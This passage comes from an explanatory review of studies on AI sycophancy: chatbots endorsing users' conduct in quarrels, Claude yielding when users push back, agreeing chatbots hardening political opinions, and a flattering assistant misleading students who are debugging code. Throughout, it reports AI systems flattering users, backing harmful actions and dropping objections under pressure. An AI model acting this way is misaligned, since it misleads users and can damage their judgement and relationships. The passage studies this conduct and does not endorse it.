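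A fairer test would include posters the forum had cleared. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same three collections and adds this check by counting how often a model blames such posters. It also uses pairs of narrators and counts how often a model clears both. A model that sides with whoever is speaking will often clear both, and this count doesn't depend on whether the forum was right.

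The figure for harmful actions varies widely between models, from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. It also covers only the replies that took an open stand, which were a minority. Across all replies, the models openly endorsed the harmful action about one time in ten. GPT-5's rate of 57 per cent, for example, is based on only 502 of about 6,400 replies. The models also had little context, because each prompt was a single sentence cut from a longer post. In one, the writer planned to keep someone waiting for a video call without explanation. GPT-5 replied that it was fine to set that boundary, while Gemini called the plan passive-aggressive.

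### Newer models and better manners

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash that companies have since replaced. Later measurements don't suggest the problem has gone away. Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 102 models they compared, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

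Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model can become less sycophantic and still lean towards the user.

Comparing models is difficult because results depend on the test. SycEval mainly measures whether a model gives in to a user about facts, while ELEPHANT, from Cheng's group, measures social sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two tests ranked the same models in opposite order, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. Results also depend on whether researchers use the ordinary chat app or the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues reached several of their models through developer interfaces,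 so people using the apps may have met more or less flattery than the study recorded.

Some tests may also count courtesy as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examines replies to the same kind of Reddit post from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the forum's top comments. The researchers rewrote the human comments to sound more receptive, meaning more openly engaged with the poster's point of view, but kept their conclusions. The rewritten comments scored higher for social sycophancy. Someone who says "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" has still objected, and the poster may be more willing to listen. The endorsement rate should be less prone to this error because it measures only whether a reply approves of the action.

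### What people ask Claude, and what happens when they argue

Usage records can show how often people ask for advice of this kind, which test prompts can't. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27 per cent of these requests, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and personal finance for 11.

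Another Claude model then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

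Conversations about relationships therefore accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance. If 6 per cent of all Claude conversations seek guidance, 12 per cent of those concern relationships and a quarter of those are sycophantic, then sycophantic relationship guidance occurs in fewer than two of every thousand conversations. Someone who consults Claude about a partner every week would encounter it far more often.

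These percentages don't contradict the much higher endorsement rates in the Science article. Anthropic measured the share of all guidance conversations that had excessive agreement, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how often replies that took a stand gave approval of any kind. Anthropic also had no human advisers to compare with and used its own model to grade its own product, though staff checked a small subset of the grades.

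Users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic is less able to stay neutral when a user pressures it and it has heard only one side. Another possible explanation is that contentious questions lead to both more pushback and more sycophancy.

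If pressure is the cause, some users do hear an objection, but the assistant drops it when they push back. Compared with hearing only agreement, this may be worse preparation for arguing with a friend, who may hold out for days. The transcripts can't show whether users carry the habit of pushing until the other side gives in over to arguments with people.

Anthropic used such cases to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a flood of one-sided detail. A second copy of Claude graded the replies. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company measured this by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, so the result describes difficult cases rather than everyday use. The company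 says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

### Young people who confide in chatbots

Surveys give a rough idea of how many young people use chatbots in this way. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Twelve per cent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, 16 per cent for casual conversation and 54 per cent for schoolwork. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 20 per cent of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did 13 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 2 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

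These questions don't mention other people. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers for the non-profit Common Sense Media, came closer to asking whether AI replaces conversation with them. It covered AI companions, defined as digital friends or characters, including assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. A third of the teenagers who had used one had at some time chosen to talk to it instead of a real person about something important or serious.

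Only the 758 teenagers who had used a companion were asked this question, but the Science article cites the result as nearly one-third of American teenagers. The share of all teenagers surveyed is about 24 per cent. Half of those who did it had done so only once or twice, and about 3 per cent of all teenagers surveyed did it frequently. Eighty per cent of the users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, while 6 per cent spent more time with the companions.

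A later survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 whom they would turn to first with their feelings or personal problems. Of these, 56 per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent a chatbot. But 37 per cent of the children who used AI had discussed such things with it at least once. Most of them presumably had someone they would rather talk to, and used the chatbot as well or when that person wasn't available.

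Perry is particularly worried about lonely children, who were more likely than average to choose a chatbot first. It was the first choice of 14 per cent of children who often felt lonely, compared with 3 per cent of those who hardly ever or never did. Common Sense Media warns that one survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children use more AI. It is also less clear that chatbots have replaced other people for lonely children, who may have had fewer people to ask in the first place.

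### Why a chat is not a lost conversation

To show that an assistant kept someone from hearing an objection, researchers would have to know what that person would have done without it. The person might have asked a friend, searched the web, or kept the problem to themselves. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12 per cent of companion users said one reason they used AI companions was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Without AI, people in these cases might not have talked to another person at all.

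Using an assistant can also lead to a conversation with another person. Thirty-nine per cent of the companion users said they had applied social skills in real life that they had practised with the AI. Usage figures don't show whether a teenager who rehearses an apology with a chatbot then calls her friend. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of the people asking for guidance mentioned other sources of support, but this category included digital sources as well as friends and family, and people who mentioned nobody may still have asked someone.

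Even when the assistant replaces a conversation with another person, that person might not have objected. The counts from the open requests for advice allow a rough estimate of the net effect. Suppose 100 people each take a problem to an assistant that objects 3 per cent of the time, and human advisers would object 19 per cent of the time. The group hears three objections from the assistant. If 40 of them would otherwise have asked a person, they miss nearly eight objections, and the group hears four or five fewer overall. If only ten would have asked a person, they miss about two, and the group hears about one more than it would have without the assistant. The group hears the same number of objections with or without the assistant when about one person in six would otherwise have asked someone.

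Friends probably object less often than strangers on Reddit, which would raise that share. But a friend who saw the quarrel may know things that the user left out, so one objection from her could be worth several from an assistant. The calculation also omits the extra approval that everybody receives, which could itself do harm if Mutz's later view is right.

Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. The interviews could show what people did next, but people would still have to guess whom they would have asked without Claude. For firmer evidence, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, then measure how much time they spend with others.

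## Experiments with a single conversation

People choose when to consult a chatbot and what to tell it, so usage figures can't show how an agreeable reply affects them. Cheng and colleagues removed part of that choice in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to receive either approval or disapproval of what they had done in a quarrel.

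### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first two experiments, Studies 2a and 2b, 1,605 people read about a quarrel and imagined that it was their own. Cheng and colleagues adapted four quarrels from posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. They chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had judged the poster not at fault, and they didn't tell participants the forum's verdict. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of their actions or took the forum's side. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

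People may not care much about a quarrel they have only read about, so the 800 participants in Study 3 each recalled a conflict from their own past that resembled at least one of four examples. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Cheng gives the example of a talk with an ex or a friend that led to mixed feelings or misunderstandings. Participants discussed their conflict with a model for eight rounds of messages.

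The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes two of these chats, both about a sibling the user had not invited. The approving model supported one user's decision not to invite their sister and praised the user's efforts to communicate. The disapproving model told another user that leaving out their brother was unjustified and pressed them to consider his point of view.

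In all three experiments, people who had received approval felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. The averages in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and rounded percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Outcome | After disapproval | After approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a (imagined) | Feeling in the right | 3.3 | 5.3 | +62% |
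| Study 2b (imagined) | Feeling in the right | 3.6 | 5.1 | +43% |
| Study 3 (real, live chat) | Feeling in the right | 4.2 | 5.2 | +25% |
| Study 2a (imagined) | Willingness to repair | 5.2 | 3.7 | −28% |
| Study 2b (imagined) | Willingness to repair | 4.9 | 3.9 | −21% |
| Study 3 (real, live chat) | Willingness to repair | 4.9 | 4.4 | −10% |

The live chat had the smallest effects, about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. Judging by the confidence intervals, these are about 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are the best guide to everyday use, since people normally ask assistants about their own quarrels rather than a stranger's.

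The effects were probably smaller because people know far more about their own quarrels. Someone who has only read a paragraph about a dispute has little information with which to question the reply. People who lived through the dispute may have made up their minds long ago, and may also want to keep the friendship. Even after eight rounds of approval, average willingness to repair the relationship stayed slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

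### The letters

Giving a rating takes little effort, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose actions the model had disapproved of, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose actions it had approved of. This analysis was exploratory, but the gap is large, and writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is.

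The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. That could explain the letters, because people find it hard to apologise for harm they haven't thought about. Cheng told Michigan Public that people who talked to the affirming model "became more self-centered".

Some participants may have apologized because the disapproving model's responses made it obvious that an apology was expected. After eight rounds of criticism, a participant could apologize without having changed their mind, much like the students who adopted a partner's answer because they were afraid of looking incompetent. The ratings suggest that this doesn't fully explain the apologies, but people can also adjust ratings to please a critic.

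An apology is not always an improvement. In the imagined quarrels, forum users had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, the researchers told the model to disapprove, so it may have encouraged some participants to apologise to a friend who had treated them badly. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by asking participants for conflicts like their examples, but nobody heard the other person's account. The live chats therefore show that a model can change how people judge their own conduct, but not how often the change made their judgement fairer.

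### Labels, tone and apparent objectivity

In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people discount approval when they think it comes from a machine. AI systems wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had written theirs, and the others were told that an AI system had. Approval made people feel in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about the same amount in both groups. Participants who thought a person was responsible did rate the reply as better, and they rated the adviser's integrity about one point higher on the seven-point scale.

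Study 2a varied the tone in the same way, with some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy, and that telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't make the AI's replies less persuasive.

The second conclusion is a little too strong. With about 200 people in each of its four groups, Study 2b could easily have missed a label that weakened the effect by a quarter, though it would probably have detected one that removed most of the effect. The result for tone agrees with Batista and Griffiths's number game, in which enthusiastic praise did no clear harm. In both cases, a company could make its assistant sound less warm and barely reduce the problem.

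Approval had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. They felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than other participants who received approval. Many participants called the approving models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues think this makes the approval more dangerous, because people take it for an impartial verdict.

People's existing views of their own conduct could also have affected how objective they found the adviser, since this was not randomly assigned. People who already thought they were in the right would tend to see approval as fair, and people who already felt guilty would tend to see disapproval as fair. Approval would then seem to have a stronger effect among those who trusted the adviser's objectivity, even if trust had no influence on anyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to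 vary how objective the adviser seems.

Age, sex, personality and familiarity with AI did not explain the effects, although in Study 2a approval was more convincing to people with a positive attitude to AI. Cheng and colleagues infer that almost anyone can be susceptible. The participants all lived in the United States and were 38 years old on average, so the experiments provide little evidence about teenagers, Perry's main concern, or about countries where people apologize differently.

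### Political opinions

In a private quarrel, the assistant has only the user's account, but on a political question it can also supply facts the user has never heard. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions with 3,285 people.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, had a short chat with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another to a chatbot instructed to question them. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without any instructions, and a control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this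 with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other subjects: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Agreement made opinions more extreme, meaning further from the midpoint of the scale, and disagreement made them less extreme. In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) quotes figures that seem to come from the gun-control experiment. The agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

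These changes are small. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, someone who rated their support for gun control at 80 would end up at just under 83 after talking to the agreeing chatbot. The changes also followed a brief chat on a subject most Americans had already heard plenty of arguments about.

If both changes in extremity are relative to the control group, which chatted about pets, the agreeing and disagreeing groups ended up 4.96 points apart, and agreement accounts for 54 per cent of that gap. Without the control group, Rathje and colleagues could not have said how much of the gap came from agreement hardening opinions and how much from disagreement softening them.

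Thinking about a subject might be enough to harden an opinion on it, and people who talk about pets aren't thinking about guns. The chatbot without instructions is a useful comparison because it discussed gun control. Iyer reports that it had no significant effect on how extreme people's opinions were, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make them more extreme.

That result also suggests that the instructed chatbot agreed more than an ordinary one does about politics. In the number game, by contrast, the default chatbot was no better than the confirming one. Perhaps companies train their models to be careful about political topics like gun control but not about number sequences. A finding about a chatbot instructed to agree therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the chatbots people ordinarily use.

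### Facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells users that they have a point and gives them further reasons to think so. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the agreeing chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view, while others only validated it. The disagreeing chatbots either gave facts against the user's view or challenged it without giving facts.

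People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat.

The experiment had fewer than 300 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect of validation alone. But the finding is what one would expect from the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which well-chosen true facts were enough to mislead a trusting user. People in the experiment also could not see which facts the chatbot had left out.

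The finding also fits the quarrels, even though an assistant has no statistics on whether a user was right to leave their brother off a guest list. It can still choose which considerations to mention, and the approving replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to leave out the brother's side. In both settings, the content of a reply seems to have influenced people's judgement more than its warmth did.

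If so, an assistant could stop complimenting its users and still entrench their opinions by giving them arguments for only one side. It could also be kind to them while presenting the other side. Users might be slow to notice the difference, because the arguments would affect their opinions more than the friendliness they enjoyed.

Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. An ideal reasoner who knew about those instructions would discount both. In the gun-control experiment, the disagreeing chatbot still moved people towards the middle, even though participants thought it was biased.

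The disagreeing chatbot also had the opposite effect to the Twitter account that Bail and colleagues paid Republicans to follow, perhaps partly because a chatbot can respond to what a person says. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

Besides affecting political opinions, talking to an agreeing chatbot made people more inclined to rate themselves better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. A conversation partner who admires someone's reasoning could plausibly have this effect, even in a short chat about immigration. The effect may not outlast the chat.

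### Agreement compared with what

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition or a chat like the one about pets, so their experiments can't show whether it was approval or disapproval that changed people's minds.

In the live chat, people rated their own conduct at about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. If they would have given themselves 4.2 without any chat, approval raised their rating by a point and disapproval had no effect. If they would have given themselves 5.2, approval had no effect, and the whole difference came from criticism that made the other group reconsider. The 25 per cent difference would be the same in either case, or if their rating without a chat would have fallen somewhere in between.

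In the first case the assistant adds praise, and in the second nobody offers criticism. Either way, a user who has wronged a friend may stay convinced that they did nothing wrong. If praise causes the harm, a company can fix it by making the assistant stop praising, but if the cause is a lack of criticism, the assistant has to object or the user has to ask someone who will.

In the live chat, the approving model was also more realistic than the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues matched its rate of endorsing users to that of commercial assistants. Few people have ever used anything like the disapproving model, because commercial models seldom object openly. The experiment therefore compares something like today's assistants with an unusually stern alternative, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if people had no assistant.

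*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closest to filling this gap. Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford led the study, and her colleagues included Cheng and Cheng's co-author Cinoo Lee. They compared an agreeing assistant with a neutral one.

Building the neutral assistant took two steps, because a model without special instructions already leans towards the user. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any remaining approving language. Ibrahim and colleagues checked the result using another model's judgements and ratings from participants, who were asked about both implied and explicit approval.

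A preregistered study of 1,099 people compared an agreeing assistant with a neutral one to test whether agreement turns users against the other person in a conflict. After a single conversation about a conflict scenario, people who had talked to the agreeing assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at perspective-taking.

The study was large enough for this result to be informative. If half the participants talked to each assistant, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on feeling in the right in the live chat, about 0.6 standard deviations, or one as small as the effect on willingness to repair.

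Ibrahim and colleagues could have found no change in blame even if approval had made people more satisfied with their own conduct. A user who forgot a friend's birthday, for example, may decide that forgetting was reasonable without holding anything against the friend. Some participants may also have taken the neutral assistant's failure to object as approval, despite the editing. Both groups would then have received some form of approval, so we would expect little difference between them.

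Other results from the same paper point in the same direction, with one exception. In its three-week experiment, people felt more certain of their views after talking to the agreeing assistant than after talking to a challenging one, but not significantly more than after talking to the neutral one. The agreeing assistant also did not make them rate themselves more favourably against the average person than the neutral one did (d = 0.06), which casts some doubt on whether the inflated self-ratings in the political experiments generalise. The exception is a single-conversation experiment in which 391 people rated the agreeing assistant higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39), which suggests that approval alone can make people feel surer of their next step.

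Part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from missing criticism, not added praise. This would fit Perry's concern about what people lose when nobody objects. It would also mean that a company might not solve the problem by making its assistant neutral. The neutral assistant was supposed to offer several perspectives, but people who used it were no better at taking the other person's perspective than people whose assistant had agreed with them.

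### The exchange in Science

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned the choice of comparison in a letter to Science in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments had shown a causal effect, but argued that the highly rated online comments and expert replies with which Cheng and colleagues had compared the models may be a poor guide to how people talk to one another in ordinary life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng wrote, as quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng added that a less sycophantic assistant might put people off by seeming less empathetic and being less pleasant to use.

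The objection about human advice, which concerns how often assistants agree, also applies to the experiments. If a friend would also have taken the user's side, a disapproving chatbot is a poor stand-in for that friend.

Cheng and colleagues conceded much of this in their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. People use one assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role, so no single human comparison can be right. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users regard assistants as objective outsiders. Judgements from paid online workers had given similar results. They wrote that it "remains an open question" whether people closer to the user would differ more or less from the models.

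They also cited the experiments on tone as evidence that a warm, friendly manner does not explain the effects. This answers the concern that they had mistaken friendliness for sycophancy. But the experiments don't show whether approval or disapproval was responsible, because the responses in both tones expressed one or the other.

A disinterested stranger is a sensible standard for judging whether an assistant is biased towards its user, but the harm from consulting the assistant depends on what the user would have done otherwise. If approval has no more effect than a neutral reply, disapproval accounts for the whole half-point difference in willingness to repair. The human advisers openly objected to 19 per cent of the requests for advice. On that assumption, replacing them with an assistant that never objects would lower average willingness to repair by about 0.1 points on the seven-point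 scale. It would fall by the full half-point in quarrels like the ones from the forum, where the outsiders had blamed the user every time, and not at all for someone who would otherwise have kept the quarrel to themselves.

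## Experiments on decisions with a group that had no chatbot

The experiments on quarrels compared one chatbot with another, so they couldn't show what people would have decided on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann instead had 1,510 American adults make some decisions with a chatbot and some without. The ordinary chatbot mostly argued for whatever the user was already inclined to do, yet it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. This is the strongest experimental result against the fear that agreeable assistants entrench their users, although most of the decisions were about money.

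### From a first leaning to a final choice

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so that they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger, and choosing how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Each participant did ten tasks in random order, three or four under each of three conditions: no chat, an ordinary chatbot, and a more sycophantic one.

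In one four-step task, participants had $1,000 to invest for a year. They could split it between a savings account paying 2 per cent and a fund of shares that had returned about 5 per cent a year but could lose money.

1. Participants read the description and answered two questions to show that they had understood it.
2. They clicked a button to say whether they were leaning towards savings or the fund.
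3. Those without a chatbot went straight to the decision. The others sent an opening message that described the choice and their leaning, then chatted for between two and a half and four minutes.
4. They moved a slider to show how much they would put in the fund.

The researchers carried out one of each participant's decisions, chosen at random. If it was this one, they would pay the participant a year later, based on how the fund had done.

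One participant who leaned towards savings talked to the ordinary chatbot. It replied that savings could "buy peace of mind" and asked how the participant would feel if the fund fell by 15 per cent. They said it would bother them. The chatbot then suggested putting 80 per cent in savings and 20 per cent in the fund, and the participant put $200 in the fund. Conlon and Schwardmann used another model to count the arguments in each chat, and in this one it counted three for the participant's leaning and one against.

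The chatbot agreed with the participant's leaning but also named an amount. Someone who had planned to put everything into savings would have moved towards the middle by following its advice. Similarly, the more sycophantic chatbot praised a participant who leaned towards the fund, but it later suggested splitting the money evenly. That participant put $650 in the fund.

### A narrower gap

The instructions for the two chatbots differed by one sentence, which told the more sycophantic one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". In each task, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreement entrenches people, this gap should be wider after a chat. The table gives the average gap across all tasks, in standard deviations.

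| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the gap between the two sides still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People on both sides moved by about the same amount. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of this effect, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

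Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10 per cent predicted that the gap would shrink at least as much as it did. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for these predictions, which may have made a wider gap seem more likely.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. A chat can't push people further towards an option they leaned towards and would have chosen anyway, so if it merely makes some of them waver, the gap narrows. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about these three choices in place of the choices themselves, the gap narrowed by 0.14.

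Wavering can't explain the whole result. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The estimated gap also narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only widening that was nearly statistically significant was in a task that asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

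Extra sycophancy did affect how confident people were. Participants rated how sure they were that the best decision lay on one side of a fixed point, for instance that it was right to give the stranger more than $1.50. After the more sycophantic chat, people with opposite leanings were 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure than people who had not chatted. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect. Critics of sycophancy fear this kind of divergence, though the effect was small and people's choices did not move apart.

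### Other models and the demand for flattery

A comparison with 102 other models, using the opening messages from the same tasks, suggests that the ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was not unusually even-handed. The result would matter less if it had been. About three-quarters of the other models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. The ordinary chatbot is therefore a fair stand-in for what people use, at least for questions like these. The comparison can't show how the models would rank on questions about a friend or a partner.

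Companies could still make their assistants more sycophantic if users wanted it. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on the answer for a small random share of them. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users always preferred more flattery.

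Both chatbots were sycophantic, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked an impartial one better. In most of the tasks, participants could earn money by deciding well, which gave them a reason to want good advice. Someone who turns to an assistant for comfort after an argument with their sister may care less about accuracy. Participants were also more eager to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones.

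### How useful information could survive flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with their model, in which users expect flattery and correct for it, so they still get the information in the reply.

Suppose one investor thinks the right amount to put in the fund is $700, and another thinks it is $300. The chatbot's own estimate is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards the user's opinion, so it recommends $600 to the first investor and $400 to the second. If both know about the shift, they correct for it and conclude that the chatbot's real estimate is $500. If each then gives this estimate and their own opinion equal weight, they will invest $600 and $400, which reduces the gap between them from $400 to $200.

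In general, the change in the gap equals w × [2 × (β − b) − initial gap], where w is the weight users give the advice, β is how far the chatbot shifts its advice, and b is how far users expect it to. If users correctly predict the shift, 2 × (β − b) is zero, and the gap narrows by the same amount however sycophantic the chatbot is. If the chatbot shifts its advice by $200 when users expect $100, the gap in the example shrinks only to $300. This matches the finding that extra sycophancy weakened the effect.

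But the narrower gap doesn't prove that people discounted the advice. If the two investors had taken the original advice at face value, they would have invested $650 and $350, which is still closer together than where they started. In this model, flattery moves trusting users further apart only when the advice is more extreme than their own opinions. When the answer is an amount, an assistant can agree with someone's leaning and still moderate it. But in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot could only back one of two answers, so every supportive reply moved a trusting user further.

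The best evidence for discounting comes from comparing participants by how often they used AI. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among those who used AI tools at least once a week, and by 0.10 among the others. Regular users may have learned how much flattery to expect. But they also found the chats more useful, so they may just have given the advice more weight.

The results for the more sycophantic chatbot help to separate these explanations. If regular users were better at discounting flattery, the gap should also have narrowed more for them when they talked to this chatbot, but it narrowed by only 0.03 in both groups. The model predicts this result if regular users trusted the advice more, because advice that moves people in neither direction on average has no average effect, however much weight they give it. Greater trust therefore fits the data slightly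 better than discounting, though Conlon and Schwardmann did not design the experiment to tell the two apart.

The idea that information matters has better support. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was narrower when the chatbot gave more facts and wider when more of its arguments supported the user. Neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions the chatbot asked made a difference. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which agrees with the finding of Rathje and colleagues that facts hardened political opinions more than validation did. These are only correlations, and people who already had doubts may have asked for more counterarguments.

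### Students who could not judge the advice

An agreeable assistant can do more harm when users don't know enough to question it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which programs learn from data to make predictions. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair one program with a sycophantic chatbot, and the same time to repair another with a less sycophantic one. The researchers planted four faults in each program and varied which chatbot the students used first. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected those ideas.

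Students gained an average of 49 points with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the faulty program and 100 is its performance with every fault repaired. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally, but they spent about 47 per cent of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3 per cent with the other. One student asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code, and spent several messages trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

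Correction did not always work either. Another student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a program could not be overfitting, which is when a program learns quirks of its examples instead of general patterns. The chatbot explained that it was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and then rated the chatbot unreliable.

Bo and colleagues' experiment had no group without a chatbot. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot gained 5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they might have done no better alone. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, but only the less sycophantic one used them to correct the student. Ordinary assistants don't get this information, so the experiment probably overstates how much students would gain from making one less sycophantic.

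The results are compatible with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose more sycophantic chatbot also improved accuracy less reliably than the ordinary one. The tasks made different demands too, since anyone can judge whether a 15 per cent loss would upset them, but a beginner can't easily tell when working code solves the wrong problem.

The students' comments make it less plausible that they consciously discounted the flattery, because most seem not to have noticed it. When interviewers asked how the two chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students (71 per cent) mentioned nothing related to agreement. They rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and several blamed their own questions for the poorer answers.

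Experience with chatbots seemed to protect some students. Bo and colleagues asked them how sure they were of 12 statements about each program, and scored the answers from −100 (certain and wrong) to 100 (certain and right). Compared with the other version, the sycophantic chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points among lighter users of chatbots, but by only about 4 among heavier users. Heavier users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. They may have had better habits, such as always asking for alternatives or drawbacks, a practice two students described. With so few students, the difference could also be due to chance.

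### Why a quarrel is different from an investment

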